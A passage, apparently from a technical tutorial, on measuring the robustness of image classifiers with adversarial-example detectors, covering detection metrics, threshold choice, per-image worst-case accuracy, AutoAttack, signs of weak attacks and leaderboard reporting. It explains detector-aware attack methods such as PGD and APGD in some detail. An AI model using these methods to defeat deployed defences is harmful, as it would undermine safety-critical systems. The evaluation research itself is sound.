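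The bound is too low in the second case because it treats a share of successful attacks as a share of all images. The 750 missed attacks are 88% of the successful ones but only 75% of the test set. The bound is also pessimistic, according to Tramèr, because it can count an image twice. If the detector also rejected 20 of the 50 mislabelled clean images, the FPR would rise to 7% and the gray-box bound would fall to 78.9%. Robust accuracy would still be 82%, because those 20 images were already errors.

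The clean error in this formula must be the classifier's plain test error. Tramèr's formal definition of a detector's risk counts rejected clean images as errors, so using that risk on clean images here would count false alarms twice. In one of his examples, a detector for CIFAR-10 has 95% clean accuracy, an FPR of at most 20% and an FNR of at most 19%, so the bound is 1 − (20% + 19% + 5%) = 56%. Counting the false alarms twice could lower the bound to 36%.

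A lower bound calculated this way applies only to the attack used to measure the FNR. If a paper tested a weak attack, a stronger one may reduce accuracy well below the bound. Tramèr therefore treats the bound as the paper's claim and checks whether that claim is plausible. He mostly left out papers that reported only an AUC, because an AUC doesn't give a useful bound. He encourages detector designers to report robust accuracy with detection themselves.

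### Moving the threshold

The example so far used an FPR of 5%. Here is the same system with a stricter limit on false alarms and with a looser one, again assuming that all false alarms fall on correctly labelled images:

| | FPR 1% | FPR 5% | FPR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images labelled correctly and accepted | 940 | 900 | 750 |
| Gray-box: fools classifier / detector catches | 920 / 700 | 880 / 800 | 735 / 725 |
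| Gray-box: robust accuracy (bound) | 72% (70%) | 82% (81%) | 74% (74%) |
| Detector-aware: fools classifier / detector catches | 890 / 20 | 850 / 100 | 710 / 300 |
| Detector-aware: robust accuracy (bound) | 7% (below zero) | 15% (2%) | 34% (17%) |

Tightening the false-positive limit from 5% to 1% wrongly flags 40 fewer clean images but lets 140 more gray-box attacks through. Loosening it from 5% to 20% stops 70 more of those attacks but wrongly flags 150 more clean images. The 5% limit therefore gives the fewest errors of the three against the gray-box attacker. A 20% limit is better against the detector-aware attacker, because so many attacks get through that the additional ones caught outnumber the extra false alarms.

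A setting of 20% may still be a poor choice. Robust accuracy is calculated as if every image were attacked, and at this threshold the system answers correctly on only 75% of clean images. If attacks are rare, most operators would prefer 90% on clean images. An evaluation should therefore report the share of clean images that the system accepts and labels correctly, along with robust accuracy.

Some trade-off of this kind may be unavoidable. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves, in its mathematical setting, that performance on clean inputs trades off against robustness no matter how a system chooses which inputs to reject. *A Few Large Shifts* notes that papers on detection often leave out how the threshold affects the whole system, and proposes a way to choose the threshold that gives a lower bound on overall accuracy.

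### SR@N, bypass rate and JOINT@5

Bryniarski and colleagues report SR@5, a case of SR@N, where N is the detector's FPR in percent. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every attack produces the target label and the detector catches 6% of them, or that the detector catches none and 6% of the attacks fail to produce the target label.

The bypass rate, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far use, counts only attacks that have already fooled the classifier. It is the share of those that the detector accepts, so it equals the FNR at the same threshold. If $s$ is the share of attacked images on which the attack fools the classifier and $B$ is the bypass rate, the share of attacks that get through is $sB$. If the evaluator attacks exactly the images that the system labels correctly and accepts when clean, and these make up a share $a$ of the test set, then

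$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} = a\,(1 - sB).$$

For the detector-aware attack at 5% FPR, $a$ = 90%, $s$ = 850 / 900 = 94.4% and $B$ = 88.2%. About 83.3% of the attacks get through, and robust accuracy is 0.9 × 16.7% = 15%, as before.

If the attacks are targeted, $sB$ is SR@N, and the formula overstates accuracy because SR@N does not count attacks that produce a wrong label other than the target. Bryniarski and colleagues say that untargeted attacks are generally an order of magnitude easier.

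The formula can estimate robust accuracy when a paper doesn't report it. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's classifier labels 93.4% of clean test images correctly, their system rejects 5.6% of clean images, and 57.2% of successful PGD attacks get past it. Between 96.4% and nearly 100% of their targeted attacks fooled the classifier. If the attack works equally well on all correctly labelled images, robust accuracy is between about 38% and 42%, depending on how many false alarms fall on images that the classifier mislabels. Tramèr's bound gives 31%. Because these attacks had fixed targets, the true accuracy is probably lower than the estimates.

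Bryniarski and colleagues also report SR@50, where the detector rejects half of all clean images and robust accuracy can't exceed 50%. Such an extreme threshold may help only a little. For the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector at ε = 0.01, moving to it lowered the attack's success rate only from 93% to 77%. The classifier's accuracy was 94%, so the same formula gives a robust accuracy of roughly 6% before the change and at most 12% after it.

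*TriScore* (2026), which describes a detector for images unlike the training data, uses a similar measure called JOINT@5. This is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts at an FPR of 5%. Subtracting it from 100% gives an upper limit on robust accuracy with detection, since false alarms would lower the figure further. The evaluation covers four networks and varies the weight that the attack gives to the detector:

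| Network | JOINT@5, attack ignores the detector | JOINT@5, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

The network that looked safest against the first attack did worst against the second. Putting too much weight on the detector made the attack much weaker, and JOINT@5 for Swin-T fell back to 21.6%. JOINT@5 alone doesn't show whether the first attack on Swin-T failed because the detector caught most of the altered images or because the attack didn't fool the classifier. An evaluation that gives a combined figure should therefore also give the attack's success rate and the detection rate.

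### Errors among accepted inputs

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, also combine clean errors and missed attacks, but divide by a different number. Their confidence-thresholded robust error is

$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\text{images with an accepted version that the classifier mislabels}}{\text{images with any accepted version}},$$

where a "version" is the clean image or any allowed perturbation of it, and the system accepts a version if the classifier's highest probability is at least τ. With τ = 0 the system accepts everything, and the formula gives ordinary robust error.

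In the thousand-image example, suppose that no altered version of a wrongly rejected image gets through. At 5% FPR, the detector-aware attack leaves 750 missed attacks and 50 accepted clean errors among 950 images, which is an error of 84% by Stutz and colleagues' measure and 85% by Tramèr's. At 20% FPR, the errors are 57.5% (460 / 800) and 66%. The gap widens because Stutz and colleagues' measure leaves rejected images out of the denominator instead of counting them as errors, as Tramèr's does. By Stutz and colleagues' measure, a system could reach zero error by accepting only a few very easy images.

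Stutz and colleagues prevent this by letting the system reject at most 1% of correctly labelled clean images. They call this a "99% true positive rate" because they treat clean images as positives.

They tested two of the feature-based detectors described earlier, LID and Mahalanobis, along with classifiers that reject images with low confidence. Their own method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains a network to be unsure about attacked images so that a confidence threshold can reject them. These are the errors at an L∞ budget of 0.03 (lower is better):

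| System | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| LID detector | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 73.0% | 94.1% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 56.0% | 62.7% |
| CCAT | 39.1% | 68.4% |

Both detectors did worse than adversarial training, although the attacks on them targeted the classifier's output rather than the detector's score. Stutz and colleagues ran each attack many times and kept the altered image with the worst detection score. A search that used the detector from the start might have made the detectors' results even worse.

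On CIFAR-10, 47.6% of attacks on the adversarially trained classifier got through, but the classifier's error was 62.7%. The difference comes largely from its mistakes on clean images, which a detection rate would not include. CCAT depends much more on rejection. In a separate test on SVHN, CCAT's error was 91.0% when it had to label every image and 38.5% when it could reject low-confidence ones.

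### When an attacker wants a rejection

Tramèr's definition doesn't count rejecting a perturbed image as an error, even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) gives the usual justification, that in many safety-critical applications a rejection is less harmful than a wrong answer. But an attacker may want the image to be rejected. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign and then needs a human to step in.

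How much this matters depends partly on whose input the attacker can change. An attacker whose altered upload to a photo site is rejected has mostly inconvenienced themselves, but one who alters a road sign can disable a service for everyone who drives past it.

Chen and colleagues found that CCAT is very easy to push into rejecting images. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test images, they found a perturbation of at most 0.02 that it rejected. That is about five of the 255 brightness levels and a twentieth of the attacker's budget. (They searched for these perturbations, so random noise of the same size might cause far fewer rejections.)

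This follows from the way CCAT trains the network. In Stutz and colleagues' setup for MNIST, the network learns to give the correct class a probability that falls quickly as the perturbation grows towards 0.3. The target is already down to about 55% at 0.02, so the training that makes large attacks easy to reject also lowers the network's confidence on tiny changes.

A simple remedy is to penalize every rejection by a fixed amount. *ATRO* (2020), a method for training classifiers that can reject, sets this penalty between zero and half the penalty for a wrong label, and notes that with a penalty of zero a system can reject everything. Chen and colleagues instead let the penalty depend on the size of the perturbation, reasoning that a system should be able to label a barely altered image, while rejection may be the best available response to a heavily altered one.

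Their "step" loss charges a rejection as much as a wrong label if the perturbation is no larger than a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget, and nothing if it is larger. The corresponding accuracy is

$$A_\varepsilon(f, \alpha) = \Pr\bigl[\, f(x') = y \text{ whenever } d(x,x') \le \alpha\varepsilon, \;\text{ and }\; f(x'') \in \{y, \bot\} \text{ whenever } d(x,x'') \le \varepsilon \,\bigr].$$

At α = 0 this is Tramèr's measure, in which a rejection counts as an error only if the image is clean. At α = 1 every rejection within the budget counts as an error, and the formula gives ordinary robust accuracy. Suppose 150 of 1,000 images withstand the detector-aware attack, but an attacker can get 50 of those 150 rejected with 5% of the budget. Accuracy is then 15% at α = 0 and 10% at α = 0.05.

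To measure a point on this curve, an evaluator needs to run two searches for each image, one within the smaller budget for a version that the system rejects and one within the full budget for a version that it accepts and mislabels. If either succeeds, the image counts as an error. An evaluator can learn little about the first search from an attack designed only to evade the detector.

Chen and colleagues also propose a defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). For each incoming image, it runs a short PGD search within a small radius and rejects the image if the label changes. Here it is applied to an adversarially trained classifier:

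| System | MNIST, ε = 0.4, α = 0 | MNIST, ε = 0.4, α = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| CCAT | 75.5% | 0.6% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 90.4% | 90.3% | 56.7% | 56.7% |

Penalizing the rejection of slightly perturbed images barely affects CPR's score but reduces CCAT's to about zero. CPR keeps its score because it rejects only images near a decision boundary. Suppose every clean image is at least three quarters of the perturbation budget from the boundary, and the system rejects anything within a quarter of the budget of it. A perturbation of up to half the budget leaves the image at least a quarter of the budget away, so the system accepts it and labels it correctly. A perturbation that uses the whole budget can push the image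 across the boundary, but by at most a quarter of the budget, so the system still rejects it.

The penalty for a rejection can also change which defence looks best. Under a "ramp" loss, the penalty falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full perturbation budget. In one version it is $(1 - r/\varepsilon)^2$ for a perturbation of size $r$, so the penalty for a rejection at a quarter of the budget is 0.56. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, when the only rejections penalised were those of clean images, CPR had a loss of 3.9%, compared with 6.0% for a classifier with a confidence threshold trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Under the ramp loss, the order reversed, with 13.3% for CPR and 7.5% for the TRADES classifier. CPR tends to reject large perturbations, and on MNIST the classifier could have labelled many of them correctly.

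The right penalty for rejecting a perturbed input depends on the application, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve rather than a single point. Chen and colleagues prove that the total loss can be calculated from the curve for any penalty that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grows. A paper with less space could give the accuracy at α = 0 and at one small value such as 0.05, which would be enough to reveal the weakness of a system like CCAT.

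Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, limit the number of rejections instead of assigning a penalty to each. They use two measures from research on classifiers that may decline to answer: coverage, the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs. Their stated goal is to minimize selective risk under attack while meeting a required coverage under attack.

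In the thousand-image example, the gray-box attack fools the classifier on 880 of 900 images, and the detector catches 800 of those. If the detector accepts the 20 images on which the attack failed, coverage under attack is 100 / 900 = 11% and selective risk is 80 / 100 = 80%, even though robust accuracy with detection is 82%. The system avoids most wrong answers by rejecting inputs, so it is useful only to an operator who has a fallback when it gives no label.

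Sournac and colleagues compared many adversarial training methods and found that several improved robust accuracy but made the model worse at ranking its errors as uncertain. Such a model makes fewer errors under attack, but a threshold on its uncertainty catches a smaller share of them. They propose a training method that also attacks the model's uncertainty estimate, and report a better balance between robust accuracy and error detection. Their main comparison uses AutoAttack, which is designed to change the label but not to evade the uncertainty threshold, so a detector-aware attack could produce more errors with low uncertainty.

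## Reporting accuracy under the strongest known attack

Robust accuracy with detection covers every allowed perturbation, and there are too many to try. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about $10^{3780}$ different images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020) that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

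An evaluator runs attacks and counts the images that none of them break, so the result is an upper limit on the true accuracy under attack. An image is broken once any attack finds a version of it within the budget that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Later attacks can only break more images, so the figure should rise only if someone finds a mistake, such as an attack that exceeded its budget. Evaluators should therefore save the attacked images for others to check.

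A few networks also come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation can change the label of certain images, which sets a lower limit on robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one such network for handwritten digits. Its designers reported 96.38% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered this to 93.96%, and the proven lower limit is 93.32%, so future attacks can lower it by at most another 0.64 points. Most systems have no useful proof, and their true accuracy could be anywhere below the measured figure.

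Adding an attack to an evaluation can raise the detection rate even when the detector misses the same images as before. Take 100 images that a system handles correctly when clean. One attack fools the classifier on 40 of them, and the detector catches 20, so the detection rate is 50%. A second attack fools the classifier on a different 40 images, and the detector catches all of those. The detection rate over both attacks is 60 / 80 = 75%, although the same 20 images still get through. Robust accuracy with detection, which counts a caught attack as a success, is 80% in both cases, so it is the better headline figure.

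The headline accuracy should be the lowest figure anyone has found, reported with the attack, the norm and budget, the threshold, the measured false-positive rate and the date. The date matters because the strongest known attack changes over time.

### The worst result for each image

Most evaluations run several attacks, and a common way to summarise them is to quote the attack with the lowest average. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend taking the worst result for each image first and averaging afterwards. Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the system withstands attack $a$ on image $x$ and 0 if the attack gets through. For $n$ images,

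$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_a s_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s_a(x).$$

The left side is the per-example worst case, and the right side is the average for the best single attack. Here are three attacks on ten images, where × means that the attack got through:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | × | × | × | × | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
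| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | × | × | × | × | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Attack C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | × | × | × | × | ✓ | 60% |
| Worst case | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | ✓ | 10% |

Each of the three attacks leaves accuracy at 60% on the ten images, but only image 10 is still classified correctly under all three. An attacker who knows the system can try every attack on an image and submit whichever version works, so 10% is the right accuracy to report.

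Averaging over attacks is even worse. Adding three attacks that never succeed would raise the average accuracy from 60% to 80% and leave the worst case at 10%. Croce and colleagues mention this kind of averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

Real attacks overlap more than these three do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-example figure. Croce and Hein also found small gaps. About the largest in their main table was for a CIFAR-10 model that had 29.1% accuracy under their best single attack and 26.9% under four attacks together. Attacks on detectors may overlap less. When Yu and colleagues changed their attack's step size, a different test in their detector caught most of the images, so an image caught at one step size may evade the detector at the other.

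Published averages are not enough to calculate per-example worst-case accuracy. If three attacks each leave accuracy at 60%, worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same images. An evaluator therefore needs to run every attack on the same images and record each attack's result on each image.

When a classifier has a detector, an attack succeeds on an image only if the same altered version both fools the classifier and passes the detector. It is easy to get this wrong by combining rates from different attacks. Suppose attack A fools the classifier on 90% of images and the detector catches 80% of those, while attack B fools it on 30% and the detector catches 10% of those. A then succeeds on 18% of images and B on 27%, so together they succeed on between 27% and 45%, depending on how much those images overlap. Combining A's success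 rate against the classifier with B's detection rate would wrongly give 81%.

### One threshold and a stated number of tries

The per-example rule makes sense only if the evaluator tests every attack against the same detector, because an operator has to set the threshold before knowing which attack will arrive. An evaluator who adjusts the threshold or retrains the detector for each attack, as Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained two of their detectors, measures several detectors when the operator can run only one.

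The dropout-uncertainty score is an extreme case, because attacks that stop early and attacks of fixed length push it in opposite directions. An evaluator who decided separately for each attack whether high or low scores count as adversarial could report good detection of both, but any single cut-off would miss most examples from one type of attack.

A paper that reports results at FPRs of 1% and 5% should give a worst case for each. Each threshold may also need its own attack run, because some attacks stop optimizing against the detector's score once the detector accepts the image. If such an attack is run only against the 1% FPR threshold, its images may be rejected at the stricter 5% FPR threshold, even though a little more optimization would have made them pass.

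Papers on randomised defences also need a rule for counting tries. If an altered image gets past the defence half the time, a paper could report "attack success" as 50% for a single submission, 99.9% for at least one success in ten submissions, or 0.1% for success in all ten.

Athalye and colleagues checked their own attacks with the strictest count. One defence they studied, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had 0% accuracy under the ordinary count and stayed below 10% even when an image had to be mislabelled ten times out of ten to count as broken. The strictest count favours the defence, so it suits someone who wants to show that a defence fails. A fair headline figure for a claim that a defence works is the average for one submission, along with the chance of at least one successful attack in as many tries as the real system allows.

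Taking the worst case over several attacks can also accidentally give the attacker extra tries. Croce and Hein ran randomised defences five times and chose, for each image, the attack with the best average. If two attacks each succeed half the time on an image, the higher of their two five-run success rates will average about 62% by chance. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the attack on one set of random draws and measuring its success on another.

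### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Many papers on robust classifiers report accuracy under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to work without any tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a rescaled margin loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, also with nine targets.
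- Square Attack, a random search that sees the classifier's scores but not its gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The first three take 100 steps per run. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed interval. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the best image so far. The shrinking steps let it search widely at first and more finely later.

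The rescaled loss, called the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), corrects a weakness of cross-entropy. With $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ as the largest and third-largest logits, its untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}.$$

For the cat picture with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. If a network multiplied all its logits by 100, its labels and this loss would stay the same. But the probability of "cat" would be so close to 1 that a computer would round the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, and PGD would have no gradient to follow.

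Something similar happened with a real CIFAR-10 model that had 81.3% clean accuracy. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, which made the model look almost immune, but the untargeted DLR version reduced it to 44.5% and the full AutoAttack to 40.2%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. They call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, so an evaluation can also include attacks designed for a particular defence.

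AutoAttack doesn't carry over directly to detectors because it stops working on an image once the label changes, even if a detector would reject the result. Run on the classifier alone, it is a gray-box attack that ignores the detector, so "robust to AutoAttack" may be quite a weak claim in a detection paper. Extending AutoAttack to detectors is hard because, as Bryniarski and colleagues explain, clipping can keep a perturbation within the budget but can't ensure that the detector accepts the image.

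One workaround is to treat rejection as an extra class, but an ordinary attack may then push the image into that class and leave it there. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead start from AutoAttack's images and refine each with 80 steps of detector-aware PGD.

### Signs that an attack is too weak

If an attack fails, an evaluator needs to know whether the defence or the attack deserves the credit. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues suggest checks that compare an attack with a stronger or simpler one:

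| Check | What should happen if the attack is sound |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Robust accuracy hardly changes |
| Start from ten or more random points | Robust accuracy hardly changes |
| Increase ε | Robust accuracy falls or stays level |
| Remove the limit on ε | Every image breaks |
| Compare PGD with a single-step attack | PGD breaks at least as many images |
| Run an attack without gradients | It breaks fewer images, and hardly any that PGD missed |
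| Try many random perturbations | They break nothing that PGD missed |
| Change the loss | The results differ by a few points at most |

An attack that runs for too few steps can overstate a defense's accuracy. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an ensemble of networks whose designers had tested it with ten steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell from 48% in the original test to 0% with 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Accuracy can still be overstated even if adding steps doesn't lower it. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off at a poor solution, and doubling the steps then makes no difference.

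When a detector is used, robust accuracy under a detector-aware attack should not rise as the attack's budget grows. This check doesn't work for gray-box detection, which can rise or fall with the budget. Lapid and colleagues' attacks generally did worse as the budget grew, which is a warning sign. An evaluator can partly correct for this by counting any image successfully attacked at a small budget as successfully attacked at every larger one.

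An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should succeed every time, with or without a detector, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a clean photograph of a ship that the detector accepts. Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published classifiers, and the attack failed on at least two of the ten images used for each. They conclude that the published evaluations are unreliable. That may be too strong, since an attack can fail on a few images while the overall figure is still close to correct. For one of the six, a 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled images, the public leaderboard RobustBench still listed AutoAttack's 59.53% as the lowest known accuracy in April 2026.

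An attacker who can use gradients has more information than one who can't, so a gradient-free attack should not do better than a gradient-based one. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Its designers' direct attack left the model with 80% accuracy, while adversarial images made on a different model left it with 67%. A better direct attack later reduced accuracy to 30%. The comparison should cover individual images as well as averages, because a few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds can show where the main attack goes wrong.

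Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with both the cross-entropy and DLR losses on one part of Yu and colleagues' detector. Cross-entropy left 3% robust accuracy and DLR left 68%. On Deep Neural Rejection, a detector that does treat rejection as an extra class, the figures were 2% and 20%. Cross-entropy was the stronger choice in both cases, whereas DLR was stronger on the CIFAR-10 model above, so an evaluator can't rely on one loss chosen in advance.

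They also repeated Yu and colleagues' original style of attack, with 50 steps and no gradient normalisation, which left accuracy at 77%. With 100 normalised steps, accuracy fell to 1%. They changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the missing sign.

Some of these problems are easy to detect automatically. Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators, each tied to a particular kind of failure:

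| Indicator | When it fires |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, under tiny random changes to the image |
| Silent success | An earlier step broke the image but the final one did not |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps |
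| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real system |
| Unlimited attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget |

Silent success is a flaw in the attack code itself, which returns the last image even when an earlier one worked. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD programs of four widely used libraries, and for one defence it affected 23% of the images. The problem could be worse with detectors, because an attack that alternates between two goals may meet both at one step and then lose one. The code should test the image from every step against the classifier and the detector and keep any that beats both.

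The transfer indicator is the most relevant to detection papers. It fires when an attack fools the classifier but the full system, including the detector, rejects the image. This outcome counts as a detection in a gray-box test. Pintor and colleagues regard it as a sign that the attack needs to take the whole defence into account.

None of these checks can prove that a defence works. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass everything on their checklist.

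### Several norms and gray-box results

A figure for one norm is of little use for predicting the figure for another, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results for L∞ and L2 attacks showed, and an average of the two would not accurately represent either. RobustBench keeps a separate leaderboard for each norm. Its CIFAR-10 leaderboards limit perturbations to 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2.

If a paper claims protection against both L∞ and L2 attacks, an image should count as broken when either attack succeeds. If it claims protection only against L∞ attacks, an L2 result is useful but doesn't refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues ask people who attack a defence to respect its stated limits, and to say so clearly when they go beyond them.

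Gray-box results should not be the headline figures. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with attacks that ignore the defence to be of very limited use. They explain that Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper included a zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. Carlini and Wagner now regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing the paper to justify such tests.

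An operator who expects mostly unsophisticated attacks may not want to go this far. The gray-box rate can sensibly go in an appendix, labelled with what the attacker knew. Carlini and colleagues also advise against long tables of similar attacks not adapted to the defence. A few different attacks, each carefully tuned, are more informative.

### When someone finds a lower figure

Carlini and colleagues say that if a paper claimed 99% accuracy and later work reduced it to 80%, anyone who cites the defence should give 80%, because the original result is wrong. This matters most when comparing a new detector with older ones, since it is easy to copy the older detectors' figures from their papers and forget that later work has lowered them.

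RobustBench has a practical way to record such changes. Its leaderboard shows each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, with the best known figure in the next column and a note that names the attack responsible. These are three entries for CIFAR-10 from April 2026:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a smooth substitute for part of the network |
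| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Images transferred from the model it was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts |

The leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under the strongest known attack. MeanSparse would rank first on its AutoAttack accuracy but ranks second, behind a model at 73.71%. By the same comparison, Stable Neural ODE drops from fifth to sixteenth. Even a change of one image in 10,000 counts, as when one model's accuracy went from 66.11% to 66.10%.

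The note for k-Winners-Take-All also includes a result of 0.16% from a separate evaluation. That evaluation tested a different network with the same defence, so the leaderboard gives the result only in the note, not in the column. This is a good way to report re-evaluations that required rebuilding a detector.

Croce and colleagues added a warning that AutoAttack may be unreliable. It appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The last two defences in the table have this warning, but MeanSparse does not, even though its AutoAttack accuracy was two points too high.

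The leaderboard accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying an image. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may bias the ranking, but they prefer reliable figures to a benchmark open to every defence. Yu and colleagues' detector would fail the last two conditions because it adds random noise and runs its own attack on each image. People who publish detectors can still use the same two columns and note in their own results.

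Releasing the code, the trained models and a simple command that runs the whole defence can also make re-evaluation easier. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who examined a group of defences from 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 argument against automating adaptive attacks applies to a fixed attack program. An AI agent that can read a defence's code, write an attack and revise it after a failure would work more like the researchers did. If such agents make adaptive attacks easy, stronger attacks may lower published figures sooner, and designers will have less excuse for not searching hard for attacks before they publish.

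### A completed reporting table

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report most of what a reader needs to know about their verifier. The table below covers CIFAR-10, with results averaged over three training runs. A one-sentence summary would be: "Under detector-aware APGD (L∞, ε = 8/255), robust accuracy with detection is at most about 42%, at a measured FPR of 5.6%, as of November 2026."

The 42% is estimated from the other entries by assuming that the attack works equally well on all correctly labelled images. The per-example entry has a wide range because the paper gives only an average for each attack. The three averages are almost equal, but different images may have got through each time.

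| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | ResNet-18 classifier with a separate verifier |
| Clean accuracy of the classifier | 93.4% on 2,000 test images |
| Threshold | One per predicted class, set on clean images and kept for all attacks |
| Measured FPR | 5.6% |
| What the attacker knows | Everything about the classifier and the verifier |
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label chosen in advance |
| Norm and budget | L∞, 8/255 |
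| Attacks that fool the classifier | 96.4% to nearly 100% |
| Successful attacks that the detector accepts: PGD, 80 steps | 57.2% |
| The same: APGD, 80 steps | 57.5% |
| The same: AutoAttack images refined with 80 steps of PGD | 57.1% |
| Per-example worst case over the three | Not reported; between 57.5% and 100% |
| **Robust accuracy with detection** | **Not reported; at most about 42%** |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR | 21.5% under PGD and APGD |
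| Separate result for L2, budget 3.0 | Detector accepts 95.6% of successful attacks |
| Tries allowed | One; the system has no random component |
| Checks for a weak attack | Three L∞ attacks agree; no results for doubled steps, larger L∞ budgets or gradient-free attacks on the verifier |
| Gray-box result | Not reported |
| Code | Public |
| Date | November 2026 |
| Later, lower figure | To be added with the attack, its source and the date |

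## Checking whether a claimed detection result is plausible

A good detector-aware attack takes expert time to design, and a reader who has only the detector's paper can't run one. Tramèr's 2022 paper, which defines robust accuracy with detection, also offers a check that takes a few minutes. Tramèr proves that a system whose detector withstands attacks of size ε can be used to build a detector-free classifier that withstands attacks of size ε/2 at least as often. Researchers have measured ordinary classifiers carefully for years, so a reader can compare this implied classifier with the best ones known.

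Suppose two defences are proposed for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Defence B uses a detector and has a claimed robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. Researchers would have doubted the claim for A in 2022, because the best classifier trained without external data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. The claim for B is harder to judge because people tend to assume that detection is easier than robust classification. By the theorem, the two claims are equivalent except for computing time.

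### From a detector to a classifier

Let $f$ be the system with the detector and $A_\varepsilon(f)$ its robust accuracy with detection. The theorem gives a classifier $g$ that never rejects, with

$$A_{\varepsilon/2}(g) \ge A_\varepsilon(f).$$

Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ gives a label, output that label.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and output its label.
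3. If $f$ rejects all of them, guess.

To see why this works, suppose $f$ is robust at ε on an image $x$ with true label $y$. This means that $f$ accepts $x$ and never gives a wrong label to an image within ε of $x$. An attacker changes $x$ to $\hat{x}$, which is at most ε/2 from $x$.

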